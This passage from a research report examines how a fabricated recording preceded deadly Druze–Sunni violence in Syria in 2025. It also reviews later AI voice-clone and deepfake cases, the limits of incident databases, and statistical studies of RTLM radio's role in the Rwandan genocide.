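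The same day, a convoy set out from Suwayda to help defend Sahnaya. Gunmen ambushed it at Breq, and the fighting spread south to Sura al-Kabira, the first large village in Suwayda province. About 15 houses burned there, and half the population fled.

That evening Druze leaders agreed to let government forces into the Sahnaya area to enforce a ceasefire. A wider agreement on 1 May reduced the fighting but did not end it. Israel, which had declared itself the protector of Syria's Druze, bombed targets around Damascus between 30 April and 3 May, and on 2 May struck land 400 metres from the presidential palace. Active operations in Ashrafiyat Sahnaya stopped after that strike, but the agreement was only a day old, so it is hard to tell whether the strike or the agreement ended them.

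### How many people died

The reported toll rose tenfold in about a week, partly because people kept dying and partly because each count covered a larger area.

| Date | Deaths | Who counted | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 10 | SOHR, in Sanadiki | Jaramana: four attackers, six residents |
| 29 April | 11 | Suwayda24, an activist media group, in Sanadiki | Jaramana: no breakdown |
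| 29 April | at least 13 | Rudaw | Jaramana: mostly Druze, with two government security personnel |
| 30 April | 18 | SOHR, in Rudaw | Druze-majority areas near Damascus: mostly Druze fighters |
| 1 May | at least 73 | SOHR, in The Irish Times | Whole country: some from the government side |
| After the truce | over 100 | SOHR, in New Lines | No breakdown |

The UN Commission gives no total for these days, but its local figures add up to at least 85 deaths. In Jaramana, seven armed men and reportedly eight civilians died in the clashes, and a local doctor gave New Lines the same numbers for attackers and residents. At least 40 people reportedly died in Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, and between 30 and 48 around the ambush at Breq. The Commission also mentions reports of dozens of Druze fighters killed at Sura al-Kabira, some of whom may already be counted in the Breq figure.

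If the separate battles count as one event, the outbreak was close to the threshold for mass violence and probably above it. Fewer than one in five of the deaths happened in Jaramana, where the gunmen had argued about the clip. Many of the others killed were fighters who had come to attack or defend someone else's town.

### Who made the recording

Nobody has publicly established the recording's origin. On 29 April a ministry official told The Media Line that the speaker was still unknown, and other sources told the outlet that analysts were comparing the voice with samples in databases. Any results would be the best evidence of the recording's origin, but the ministry does not appear to have published them.

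In February 2026 an activist who is not Druze wrote on social media that he had created the recording. He claimed that others spread it widely after he deleted it from his own accounts. The UN Commission mentions his claim in a footnote but neither confirms it nor gives a method. A woman interviewed for JINHA's *One year since the "Baraq" ambush* also said that the person behind the clip had admitted it was not real. She complained that he was still free.

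The Commission found that people had wrongly attributed the clip to the sheikh, so it counts as a fabricated statement, but there is no good evidence that it was a voice clone. The activist may have used his own voice, an actor, edited speech or software. If he simply spoke into a phone, he needed no better technology than the Indonesian pamphleteer of 1999, apart from the social networks that carried his words. It is also unclear who attached Kiwan's name. The Media Line describes the clip as anonymous, and DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025) calls it "somewhat mysterious", so listeners may have supplied the name.

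### Why the denial did not hold

Kiwan's denial was better than most because he gave it in person and on video, and offered a test that anyone with a phone could carry out. The test only helps against a poor imitation, since a good voice clone would have passed it and made his denial less believable. The clip probably failed the test, but it was still enough to start the violence.

One reason may be that Kiwan was a plausible suspect. The researcher Aymenn Jawad Al-Tamimi recalls in the Middle East Forum's *The Recent Violence Against Druze in Syria* that Kiwan had shared posts critical of Islam before Assad fell. The Middle East Forum is a partisan publisher, and Al-Tamimi uses the case to argue that intolerance of blasphemy is a wider problem among Muslims, but he has known Kiwan for years. He thinks the denials came too late. People had already issued calls to defend the Prophet's honour,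 and those calls expressed hostility to the Druze in general, as infidels, separatists or friends of Israel, which clearing Kiwan did not address.

The ministry's support for Kiwan was also weaker than it looked in some headlines. Sanadiki reported that the ministry's initial probe had shown he was not responsible, but the wording quoted by Rudaw was that preliminary findings "do not conclusively link" him to the recording. The ministry also thanked citizens for their "sincere and rightful" reactions in defence of the Prophet and promised to bring the speaker to justice. It presumably hoped to calm people by agreeing with them, but someone who was already angry could conclude that his anger was justified and that the culprit was still at large, quite possibly among the Druze.

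By Tuesday morning, the dispute was about more than the recording. Both sides had dead to mourn, and Druze gunmen were holding the bodies of attackers while the two sides negotiated their return. The men who drove from Suwayda the next day were going to help people under attack, and would have gone whatever they believed about the recording. Within hours, much of the violence no longer depended on the false belief, so a correction could not have prevented it.

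The denial may still have persuaded many people. Most Sunnis who heard the clip did not join an attack, and nobody knows how many of them would have if Kiwan had stayed silent.

### Other causes

A senior Druze source in Jaramana told Rudaw that the attackers used the clip as a pretext, but Al-Tamimi sees a clear chain of cause and effect going back to the blasphemy. The evidence that the clip triggered the violence is stronger than in the North Maluku case, because protests broke out as soon as it spread and the men at the checkpoint were arguing about it before the shooting.

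Druze gunmen and government forces had clashed in Jaramana at the end of February, and the town was briefly encircled. Al-Tamimi suspects that some of the attackers also wanted revenge for that episode. He adds that Jaramana is cut off from the main Druze territory in the south, which would have made it less risky to attack. This matches Horowitz's finding that rioters choose moments when the danger to themselves is low.

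Policing was poor and, in places, partisan. Officers at the Jaramana checkpoint let the gunmen through. The mayor said the security forces had fallen short and allowed the clashes to escalate. Security in Sahnaya consisted of two rival armed groups sharing a checkpoint, so a quarrel between them immediately became a battle. The UN Commission could not determine which forces carried out the murders in either town, but it concluded that the government may have violated the right to life by failing to stop them.

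Joseph Daher, a political economist, was more suspicious. He argued in New Lines that the government blames extremists for such violence and then takes control of the area in the name of restoring order. Government forces did gain access to Sahnaya through the ceasefire. But a weak government that reacted late would have gained the same access, so the outcome does not show that anyone planned it.

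Israel's role is similarly hard to assess. On 1 March, weeks before most Syrians had heard of Kiwan, its Defence Ministry said the army was preparing to defend Jaramana. The statement probably made it easier to portray the Druze as agents of a foreign enemy. Israel's air strikes began only after the fighting had spread, so they cannot explain the outbreak, though they may have shortened the fighting or made it more bitter.

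The clip is most likely why the violence began when it did and why it started in Jaramana. The number of deaths depended more on the weapons, the mixed checkpoints and how quickly each side's allies came to help.

### From April to July

A week of violence in Suwayda in July 2025 killed at least 1,707 people, most of them Druze civilians, according to Reuters' *UN says 1,700 killed in Syria’s Suweida violence, cites possible war crimes* (2026). The violence displaced nearly 200,000 more, UN News (2026) reported. A Syrian government committee counted 1,760 dead on all sides.

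The immediate cause of the violence was the kidnapping of a Druze vegetable merchant on 11 July. Armed men robbed and beat him on the highway from Damascus to Suwayda, a few kilometres past a government checkpoint. Druze fighters seized eight Bedouin men the next day, and Bedouin men then seized 15 Druze. On 13 July fighting broke out in Maqwas, a mainly Bedouin district of Suwayda city. From 14 July the government sent in about 4,000 personnel, who, with tribal fighters alongside them, killed Druze civilians in the villages and the city. Druze groups attacked Bedouin civilians and drove out almost the entire Bedouin population. From 17 July thousands of tribal fighters from across Syria came to Suwayda and burned nearly every home in about 35 villages.

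Two things link the July crisis to April, and the more concrete is the highway where the crisis began. The security arrangement of 30 April assigned the Internal Security Forces to protect that road. They staffed checkpoints with Bedouin or tribal members, and Druze travellers complained of theft, extortion and abduction there. Even some government officials asked for the staff to be replaced, without success. When the merchant returned to the checkpoint after his release, he allegedly recognised some of his attackers among its staff.

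The other link is that the spring fighting left Druze and Bedouin neighbours afraid of each other. According to New Lines' *In Southern Syria, Tensions Simmer Between Druze and Bedouin Neighbors* (2025), Bedouins had reportedly carried out the ambush at Breq, in which SOHR counted 35 dead. On the night of 4 May, rockets fell on the Druze village of al-Thaala and the neighbouring Bedouin community of al-Darah. Each blamed the other, and Druze fighters closed the road between them. In June, Bedouin residents of Maqwas reported a seven-day siege.

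But these two villages were quarrelling before the recording appeared. Four months earlier, someone had shot dead a Druze hunter, and rumours spread that a Bedouin teenager had done it until investigators traced the killing to an outsider. Druze and Bedouin had also fought in 2000, and they competed for pasture and water through years of drought. Most of the people the UN Commission interviewed saw the first clashes of July as a familiar local dispute that mediators would normally have settled, rather than as sectarian violence. The captives did go free on 14 July, just before the worst killing began.

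The Commission argues that the government should have foreseen the danger of sending poorly integrated troops into Suwayda, given the coastal massacres in March and the sectarian rhetoric and clashes that followed the recording in April. Saying that commanders ignored a warning in April is a weaker claim than saying that the recording caused the violence in July. Without the recording, Suwayda would still have had its militias, its feuds and a government determined to regain control. The spring fighting probably made a large outbreak more likely and more bitter, but there is no sound way to estimate what share of the 1,707 deaths resulted from it.

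A different kind of false message spread in July. Some social media channels popular among the tribes shared a 2015 video from Mosul of Islamic State fighters throwing people off buildings and claimed that it showed Druze fighters. Other channels showed a child decapitated by a projectile and claimed that Druze fighters had beheaded him. Communications in Suwayda were down from 15 to 21 July, which made such claims harder to check. The calls for tribal fighters to mobilise, however, were genuine and came from tribal leaders.

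## Cloned voices and AI-made videos, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has shown whether software made the recording that preceded the fighting in Syria in April 2025. There is better evidence that AI was used in several other fakes since 2023, but much less violence followed them. Some of the people imitated received threats, and six police officers were injured in one Indian city. No proven voice clone preceded a death in any of these cases.

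### A London mayor before Armistice Day, 2023

On Saturday 11 November 2023, London was due to mark Armistice Day, the anniversary of the end of the First World War, and host a large pro-Palestinian march. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had called the march disrespectful, and his home secretary wanted the organisers to cancel it. Two days before the march, a faked clip appeared in which Sadiq Khan, the city's first Muslim mayor, seemed to say in private that the march mattered more than the commemorations and that the police would do as he told them.

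The BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder* traced the clip to an account called HJB News, which shared anti-immigration material. The account posted it on 9 November, a few hours before it went viral, and the BBC found no earlier copy. The account's owner denied making the clip. The man who ran one of the larger accounts that shared it, with more than 58,000 followers, later apologised for sharing a fake but still suspected that Khan held views like those in the recording.

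The evidence that the Sadiq Khan clip was made with AI is fairly thin. The BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met* reports that specialist Metropolitan Police officers reviewed the clip and called it "artificial audio", but not how they reached that view. *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for ‘Remembrance weekend’ to be postponed is genuine*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, relied on the mayor's office. Khan admitted that the clip sounded a lot like him.

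Hateful comments about Khan rose sharply online. On the Saturday, counter-protesters, some connected to far-right groups, clashed with police, who made arrests for offences including inciting racial hatred. Khan said that the fake had inflamed the situation and that London "almost had serious disorder". He may be right, but the counter-protesters had other reasons to come. Senior ministers had been attacking the march in public, and the police were already warning of clashes with far-right groups. The police also put almost 2,000 officers on the streets that weekend, so anyone who attacked the marchers would have faced a high risk. Horowitz found that riots turn deadly when the risk to attackers is low.

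The police decided that the clip did not amount to a criminal offence. Full Fact later found parts of the recording spreading again on TikTok, long after it had been debunked and the march that had made it potent was over.

### A school principal near Baltimore, 2024

The strongest evidence of AI use comes from a much smaller dispute. On 17 January 2024 a recording began to spread in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that it appeared on an Instagram account about Baltimore crime that had 261,000 followers.

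Eiswert told the police that he had never said or thought such things, that he believed AI had produced the recording, and that he suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, according to WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending*. The police arrested Darien on 25 April, more than three months after the clip appeared. They said he had used the school's network to access AI software from OpenAI, according to *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal as Racist* (Lapin, 2024). Darien also had a motive, because Eiswert had opened an investigation into improper payments that Darien made to a coach who was his roommate, The Banner reported.

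In April 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal on one charge, disrupting school operations, and received four months in jail. He entered an Alford plea, acknowledging the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The case against him rested on network records, a motive and the victim's having named him as a suspect from the start. Investigators had this evidence only because he and the victim worked in the same building. A stranger who cloned a cleric's voice would leave far less evidence.

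Eiswert received threats of violence, and the school system temporarily removed him from the school, according to GZERO Media. He later sued the school system, alleging that it had refused to correct the record, and the two sides settled on undisclosed terms. If his allegation is true, the institution best placed to correct the record did not do so.

Pikesville is also the only one of these cases in which many listeners knew the supposed speaker personally. Some of them may have believed the recording was really him, which would be weak evidence that a clone can deceive the people best able to detect it. The threats and his removal don't show that they believed it, because the threats may have come from strangers on Instagram, and a school system might well remove a principal during an inquiry even if his colleagues doubted the recording.

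### Politicians in India and Nigeria, 2026

In April 2026, during an election campaign in the Indian state of West Bengal, the Muslim politician Humayun Kabir faced a damaging video. He told the news agency PTI that the state's governing party, the Trinamool Congress, had used AI to fabricate his statements because it feared losing Muslim votes. A rival party suggested that the affair might be staged. The only evidence that AI was used is Kabir's own claim, and he would have had the same reason to make it if the video had been genuine.

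A second video from the same election was clearly fake. Suvendu Adhikari of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had won and was about to become chief minister. By 7 May a clip was circulating in which he seemed to threaten to eliminate the state's Muslims, about 27% of its population. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found that the man in the later part of the clip was not Adhikari and that the voice did not match his. The lettering on the microphones was garbled, a common fault in AI-generated video, and a detection tool put the likelihood of AI as high as 98.8% at one point. The footage came from a press appearance on 6 May, where he promised that the law would deal with criminals and did not mention Hindus or Muslims.

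Das (2026), in *Video Of Suvendu Adhikari Threatening Elimination Of Muslims From Bengal Is Deepfake*, an article for the fact-checking organisation BOOM, reached the same conclusion with different detectors. He also reported that Adhikari, after winning one constituency, really had announced that he would work only for its Hindus because its Muslims had voted for his opponents. The fake exaggerated a position he already held, which probably explains why some people accepted it despite the wrong voice. On 8 May the news portal Oneindia presented the threat as real in a headline. One post of the clip drew more than 8,000 views before it disappeared from X. Neither Alt News nor Das mentions any violence.

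Three weeks later, a fake appeared in Nigeria that could have set one region against the government. In three voice notes, President Bola Tinubu seemed to say that he did not want to end the country's insecurity, because it helped his party raise money, and that he would make sure it affected the south-east more. The voice also mentioned Peter Obi, an opposition leader from the south-east. Elections were due the following year.

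Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) found that someone had embedded the voice notes in a video of Martins Otse, a popular activist known as VeryDarkMan, who seemed to be reacting to them. In the original video, which he posted on 26 May, he was reacting to an old campaign clip in which Tinubu promised electricity. Otse said the doctored version was paid propaganda meant to get him arrested for treason. Viewers who distrusted the president might have trusted Otse, which could have made the voice notes more believable to them.

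Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, listened for signs of editing and found that the voice was faster and smoother than Tinubu's, with no pauses for breath and with sentences that broke off. It then ran the recordings through a detector that scores authenticity out of 100. The voice notes scored 45, 2 and 48, while two genuine speeches by the president scored 97 and 77. Scores of 45 and 48 would be weak evidence on their own, and the comparison with the genuine speeches is imperfect. Television stations had broadcast those speeches, whereas the voice notes had passed through another person's video and several platforms, which may have lowered their scores.

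Tinubu's office immediately dismissed the audio as fabricated. About a week later, on 4 June, his spokesman announced that police had arrested a man in Benin City suspected of creating and circulating it, according to TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026). The audio spread on TikTok, Facebook, X and WhatsApp and caused a heated argument, but TRT Afrika reported no violence. The arrest does not prove the man's guilt, and he may have shared a recording that someone else made.

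### A mosque in Ujjain, September 2026

Ujjain, a city in central India, is the only one of these cases in which a crowd gathered and fought soon after the appearance of material that officials attributed to AI. The fakes apparently showed a scene rather than a speaker. The city was widening a road for Simhastha, a Hindu festival due in 2028, and the new route ran through part of an old mosque, the Shahi Masjid. The affected section was about nine feet long and four feet wide. On the night of Sunday 27 September, officials and community representatives agreed that members of the mosque would remove it themselves.

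A crowd still gathered on Monday morning, and some people threw stones. The police used canes and tear gas. Six officers were injured, according to *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* (Mehta, 2026). No deaths were reported.

The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported the police account. Officers said people had shared AI-made pictures and videos along with messages falsely claiming that the authorities would demolish the whole mosque. Some posts compared the work to the destruction of the mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, and others urged people to come and stop it. The police said one man had used Instagram on the Sunday to call people to a nearby square and another had called them to gather at two in the morning. Jagran does not describe what the AI images showed or mention any independent test of them.

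Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) gives more prominence to ordinary short videos announcing that an excavator had arrived and telling people to get to the mosque. Such videos could be made without AI, and because work on the mosque really was about to start, a viewer who checked might have found the message confirmed.

The protesters' side is poorly recorded. Mehta reports that Muslim women came to the site in large numbers later on Monday and demanded that the work stop. This suggests at least some people objected to removing any part of the mosque and would not have been satisfied by a correction about how much was being removed. There is no good evidence of how many people in the morning crowd had seen the AI images, or whether anyone came because of them.

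The police have an interest in this explanation, because their colleagues in the administration had ordered the work and blaming fakes draws attention away from that decision. In Varanasi, another Hindu holy city, police also opened eight cases over what they said were AI-generated images of the redevelopment of a riverside cremation site, according to National Herald's *8 FIRs filed in Varanasi over AI images*. Officials there said the images bore little resemblance to the real work. In both cities, the people who judged the images to be fake were on the side the images criticised.

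Ujjain's qazi, the city's senior Muslim judge, tried to calm people with a video. He said that the matter was settled, that nobody needed to visit the site and that people should ignore rumours, according to IANS's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid issue already resolved* (2026). The video described work that was already under way, so it probably reached few people before the crowd formed. At least one call to assemble had gone out on Sunday, and the agreement was only reached that night. The qazi's message was credible and came from the right person, but it could not have come much earlier because there was no agreement to announce.

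The number of accused rose quickly. Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) reported that police had booked seven people and detained 15 on the Monday evening, while Mehta reported that they had booked ten, five of them social media influencers. By Tuesday, Nai Dunia counted eight cases against more than 30 people. Amar Ujala's *उज्जैन* (2026) reported 15 arrests and said that members of the community were taking down the agreed section themselves.

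The rumour then came partly true. On 1 October, Batta (2026) reported in *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* that a minaret had collapsed during the work and accidentally damaged another part of the mosque. Nobody was hurt, but the collapse gave residents who had doubted the official assurances a reason to doubt further ones. The head of the district administration had to appeal against rumours again.

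### Anambra and Los Angeles, late 2026

In Anambra, a state in south-east Nigeria, a fake video and several deaths were part of the same conflict, but it is not clear which came first. Fighting broke out again between the neighbouring communities of Aguleri and Umuoba Anam around the start of October 2026. On 3 October, *Four more die in Anambra communal clash, as govt shuts Otuocha Market* (Oboh, 2026) described burned-out businesses, fleeing residents and a viral video in which voices ordered men to shoot on sight. Three days later, *Soludo orders end to hostilities in deadly inter-communal clash* (Ugwu, 2026) reported a death toll of at least five. On 9 October, *Anambra communal clash* (The Sun Nigeria, 2026) reported that the state governor had since brokered a peace deal and set up a commission of inquiry.

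Almost three weeks later, on 28 October, Ugwu (2026) reported in *Police arrest two over fake video to escalate communal clash* that the police were holding two people. The headline suggests that the clash had already begun when the video was made. If so, the video could have prolonged the killing but not started it. It is not established that the two people used AI, or that their case is linked to the video Oboh described. Anambra is therefore a case of a fake in a deadly conflict, but not a known case of a voice clone.

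The latest case is an audio clip of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, which she said on 4 December 2026 was AI-generated. According to Newsroom America, she also said that impersonating someone in this way "poses a serious threat to public trust" and that the clip's rhetoric was deeply offensive to her and to the communities she had spent her career fighting for. Her remark about communities suggests that the clip was a false provocation. Her office's statement is the only published basis for calling it AI-generated. Bass knows best what she has said, but outside analysis would make her denial more persuasive. Newsroom America mentions no threats or violence.

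### Who was imitated, and what followed

| Date | Who or what was faked | Who judged it AI, and how | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Sadiq Khan, mayor of London | Police specialists, method not given | Viral within hours, including through far-right groups | Online hate; clashes with police two days later, link unproven |
| Jan 2024 | Eric Eiswert, school principal | Police, from network records; Alford plea in court | Instagram account with 261,000 followers | Threats of violence; temporary removal from his school |
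| Apr 2026 | Humayun Kabir, politician | Kabir himself | Covered by a national news agency | Political row |
| May 2026 | Suvendu Adhikari, incoming chief minister | Alt News and Das, from visual faults, detectors and the original footage | Over 8,000 views for one post; one portal treated it as real | No violence reported |
| May 2026 | Bola Tinubu, president of Nigeria | Dubawa, from detectors and genuine speeches | Four platforms | One arrest; no violence reported |
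| Sept 2026 | Scenes of a mosque in Ujjain | Police, method not given | Not measured | Six officers injured; more than 30 people accused |
| Oct 2026 | Unclear (Anambra) | AI use not established | Not measured | At least five deaths, probably before the video; two arrests |
| Dec 2026 | Karen Bass, mayor of Los Angeles | Her own office | Not measured | No violence reported |

None of the people imitated was a cleric, chief or elder. Khan and Bass count as community authorities because they are local political leaders, and a school principal has some of the same standing among families. Kabir claims to speak for Muslims in his state, so he may count if his video was a fake. Adhikari and Tinubu are better described as politicians, although Adhikari's Hindu supporters may see him as more than a politician. In Ujjain, the community authority was the man who issued the denial.

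The fakes whose wording is known were also all meant to anger people who already disliked or distrusted the supposed speaker, and no leader seemed to call his own followers to violence in them. The calls to assemble in Ujjain did ask people to act, but the police attribute them to men posting as themselves. Faked instructions to followers may be rare because followers are harder to fool, or they may circulate mainly in private groups and local languages. The second possibility is more worrying, and these cases cannot rule it out.

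No deaths followed a proven clone in any of these cases. That is mildly reassuring, as convincing cloning has been cheap for much of this period. But neighbours do not often kill each other in large numbers in London, Baltimore or Los Angeles, so the absence of deaths there is weak evidence about the risk in places where they do. The cases in India and Nigeria are more relevant, but there are only a handful.

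### Forgeries that need no AI

Cheap cloning has not replaced older methods such as quote graphics, which require only a photograph and some text. On 12 September 2026, violence at a political rally in Embu, Kenya, killed at least two people. The next day, a graphic appeared with a quote attributed to the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, mocking the deputy president, who had held the rally. Africa Check's *Kenya's Interior Minister Murkomen Didn't Mock Deputy President Kindiki* (2026) did not find the quote in the minister's accounts or in credible media, and traced the graphic to a Facebook page that had repeatedly published invented quotes.

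The card appeared after the deaths, when people were angry and looking for someone to blame. A forger reacting to violence has less time to prepare than one planning to cause it, and a quote card takes only minutes to make. It also has no voice or moving face that could give it away, so a synthetic-speech detector could not catch it.

Old footage can also be used to mislead. In June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), police in Nigeria's capital dismissed a viral video of Peter Obi addressing officers. The scene was real but dated from 2024, when police had gone to his party's headquarters during a leadership dispute. The police said someone had since manipulated the video to create a false political narrative.

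### What incident counts miss and overcount

Researchers might use incident databases to study how often AI fakes lead to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that groups news articles into events. Software writes the summaries and the reasons for classifying each event, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the contents as its official view.

The OECD sets a low threshold for harm. Its *Suspect Arrested for AI-Generated Fake Voice Note of Nigerian President* (2026) classifies the Tinubu audio as an incident because it spread widely and misled people, and treats the arrest as a sign of how serious it was. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Disinformation During CJP Protests in Maharashtra*, about a 2026 protest movement in western India, applies the same reasoning. Police there identified more than 500 social media profiles, and the entry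 treats their legal action as evidence that the public was harmed. Under this approach, a government that arrests many people for their posts will seem to have more AI incidents than one that arrests nobody. Cases like Ujjain would then raise the count whether or not AI had influenced the crowd.

The classifications can also be inconsistent or wrong. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Attributes Statements to Indian Home Minister* (2025) classifies the spread of a fake clip of the minister, Amit Shah, as harm in one note but reports no harm yet in another. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Indian National Security Adviser* (2025) contains a more serious error, listing remarks by the adviser, Ajit Doval, as a deepfake. One of the articles grouped there, by Alt News, found that Doval had made the remarks and that the deepfake claim was false, so the entry counts a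 case of the liar's dividend as a deepfake.

BOOM's *The Deceptive AI Tracker* is narrower in scope and collects the organisation's own work, mostly on India. It reports 247 debunked claims, of which 89 involved voices, 102 video and 56 images. The stories listed with these totals include a webinar, advice on spotting deepfakes, court news and two articles about a politician's video that BOOM had found genuine. Some stories appear under more than one type. Many of the fakes are advertisements in which a cloned celebrity recommends an investment or a betting app. Fewer could plausibly set communities against each other, such as a 2025 video in which India's most senior general seemed to call for removing non-Hindus from the army. The tracker does not record what happened after the fakes appeared, so it cannot show how many led to threats or violence.

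The tracker is also incomplete. BOOM published its check of the Adhikari video on 12 May 2026, but the tracker lists nothing between 8 April and 15 June. AI is also only part of what BOOM checks. In three months it published 258 fact-checks about the 2024 Indian election, more than the tracker's total for AI over several years, and these included old and unrelated videos that did not involve AI.

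Both collections depend on someone noticing a fake, publishing an article about it and deciding that AI was involved. The Syrian recording preceded more deaths than all the cases in the table together, but there is no evidence that it was made with AI. A database of AI incidents therefore has no basis for including it, though leaving it out might omit the deadliest case so far.

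## Statistical studies of broadcasts, social media and violence

Incident databases list messages but cannot show how much violence would have occurred without those messages. Statistical studies estimate this by comparing places a message reached with places it missed.

Because tense places attract more propaganda and more willing listeners, researchers look for accidents that affected who received a message but had nothing to do with existing hatred. FM radio travels in nearly straight lines, so a hill can cut one village off from a transmitter while people in the next village hear it clearly. Technical failures can similarly cut off internet access. If the places that received a message and those that didn't are otherwise alike, the message probably caused any difference in violence between them.

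### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

The best-known study of this kind, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), estimated how many more people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 because of broadcasts by RTLM, a station run by Hutu extremists. Soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi in the genocide. RTLM went on air in July 1993 and quickly became the most popular station in Rwanda. During the genocide its broadcasters urged people to kill, presented the killing as self-defence and made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for it.

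RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used the transmitters' positions and power, a detailed terrain map and radio engineering software to calculate what share of each village had reception. He measured violence by the number of people local genocide courts prosecuted in each village. Nationwide, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for taking part as ordinary civilians. He had usable data for 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

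RTLM's founders probably chose the transmitter sites to reach sympathetic listeners, so reception as a whole was not accidental. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages only with others in the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to stand in the way. In simplified form, his equation was:

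log(people prosecuted) = β × (share of village with reception) + controls + commune effect + error

He estimated β at about 0.5. Because the left side is a logarithm, full reception multiplied the number of people prosecuted by about e^0.5, or 1.65, compared with no reception. But few villages had close to full reception, and in the median village the signal reached only about a tenth of the area. A one-standard-deviation increase in reception, a more typical difference between villages, was associated with 12–13% more prosecutions.

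Radio Rwanda, the state station that had carried the false warning before the Bugesera killings of 1992, was much less extreme than RTLM in 1994, and good reception of it had no measurable effect on prosecutions. This suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, rather than access to a radio. Because RTLM might have affected who was prosecuted rather than who killed, Yanagizawa-Drott also looked at a survey of about 2,400 households. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, which fits the killers' practice of targeting men and boys.

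Much of the effect on militias was indirect. Militia violence in a village was higher when more people in neighbouring villages could hear RTLM, whatever the village's own reception. A one-standard-deviation increase in reception among people within 10 kilometres was associated with about 48% more prosecutions for militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott found no sign of an effect from villages further away, or of spillover among ordinary civilians. His explanation is that RTLM won over some militia members, who then recruited others nearby, but he could not rule out that the broadcasts' content spread by word of mouth.

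Yanagizawa-Drott used his equations to predict how many people the courts would have prosecuted nationally if nobody had received RTLM. The result was about 51,000 fewer people, or 9.9% of the total. RTLM accounted for 29% of prosecutions for militia violence, or about 22,000 people, about 16,000 of them because of spillovers. It accounted for 6.5% of prosecutions for violence by ordinary civilians. These figures are for people prosecuted, not deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the broadcasts would have caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls that assumption speculative.

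The broadcasts seem to have had less effect where more Hutu had been to school. In communes where the share of household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, the effect was about half as large. Literacy made a similar difference, perhaps because literate people could read less extreme newspapers. The effect was larger where Tutsi were a small minority.

### The dispute over the estimate

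In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, Straus challenged the popular belief that radio was the main cause of the genocide. He found that the tribunal that tried the founders of the radio station RTLM had listed only about ten cases in which attacks followed a broadcast naming people or places. Even 200 such cases would account for a small fraction of the killing. The most extreme broadcasts in the surviving transcripts date from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

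Straus also drew on a 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons. None named radio as the main reason for taking part. When asked directly whether radio had led them to join the attacks, about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Most said that officials, other prominent people or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus concluded that RTLM had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by strengthening local hardliners and showing who held power.

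These findings conflict less with the later estimate than they seem to. If a militia leader heard RTLM and then recruited a man from the next village, the recruit could truthfully say that radio had not led him to join, but Yanagizawa-Drott's method would count him among those who took part because of RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain the spillovers. The evidence from transcripts is also limited, because only four of the 34 translated broadcasts are known to come from the first month, when most of the killing happened. Straus's main conclusion did not change in a 2019 version of his article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*

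Straus argued that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* pointed out, about an earlier version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, that estimating the effect of reception in particular villages cannot disprove this. All the villages were in a country where the government was already organising a genocide.

Danning (2018), who then worked for an American free-speech group, criticised the method more directly in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* Danning argued that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's data fewer than 20% of people had reception. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where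 the signal was better than in the valleys where some of them lived. One militia member spent his mornings listening to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard.

This criticism is reasonable, but it does not explain why prosecutions were higher where reception was better. If people everywhere had heard RTLM about equally, reception should have made little difference to the killing. An imprecise measure of exposure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, and would exaggerate it only if the errors were related to violence. Danning suggests the errors might not be random, since the terrain could have influenced whether families settled on hillsides or in valley bottoms, but he does not show which way this would bias the results.

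Danning also examined whether reception helped to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and tested it on the rest. Given two villages, the model identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it. For militia violence, the two figures were identical. This is good evidence that reception was not a major reason why some villages were more violent than others. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because a factor can cause a tenth of the violence and still barely change the ranking of villages, especially when most villages had little reception.

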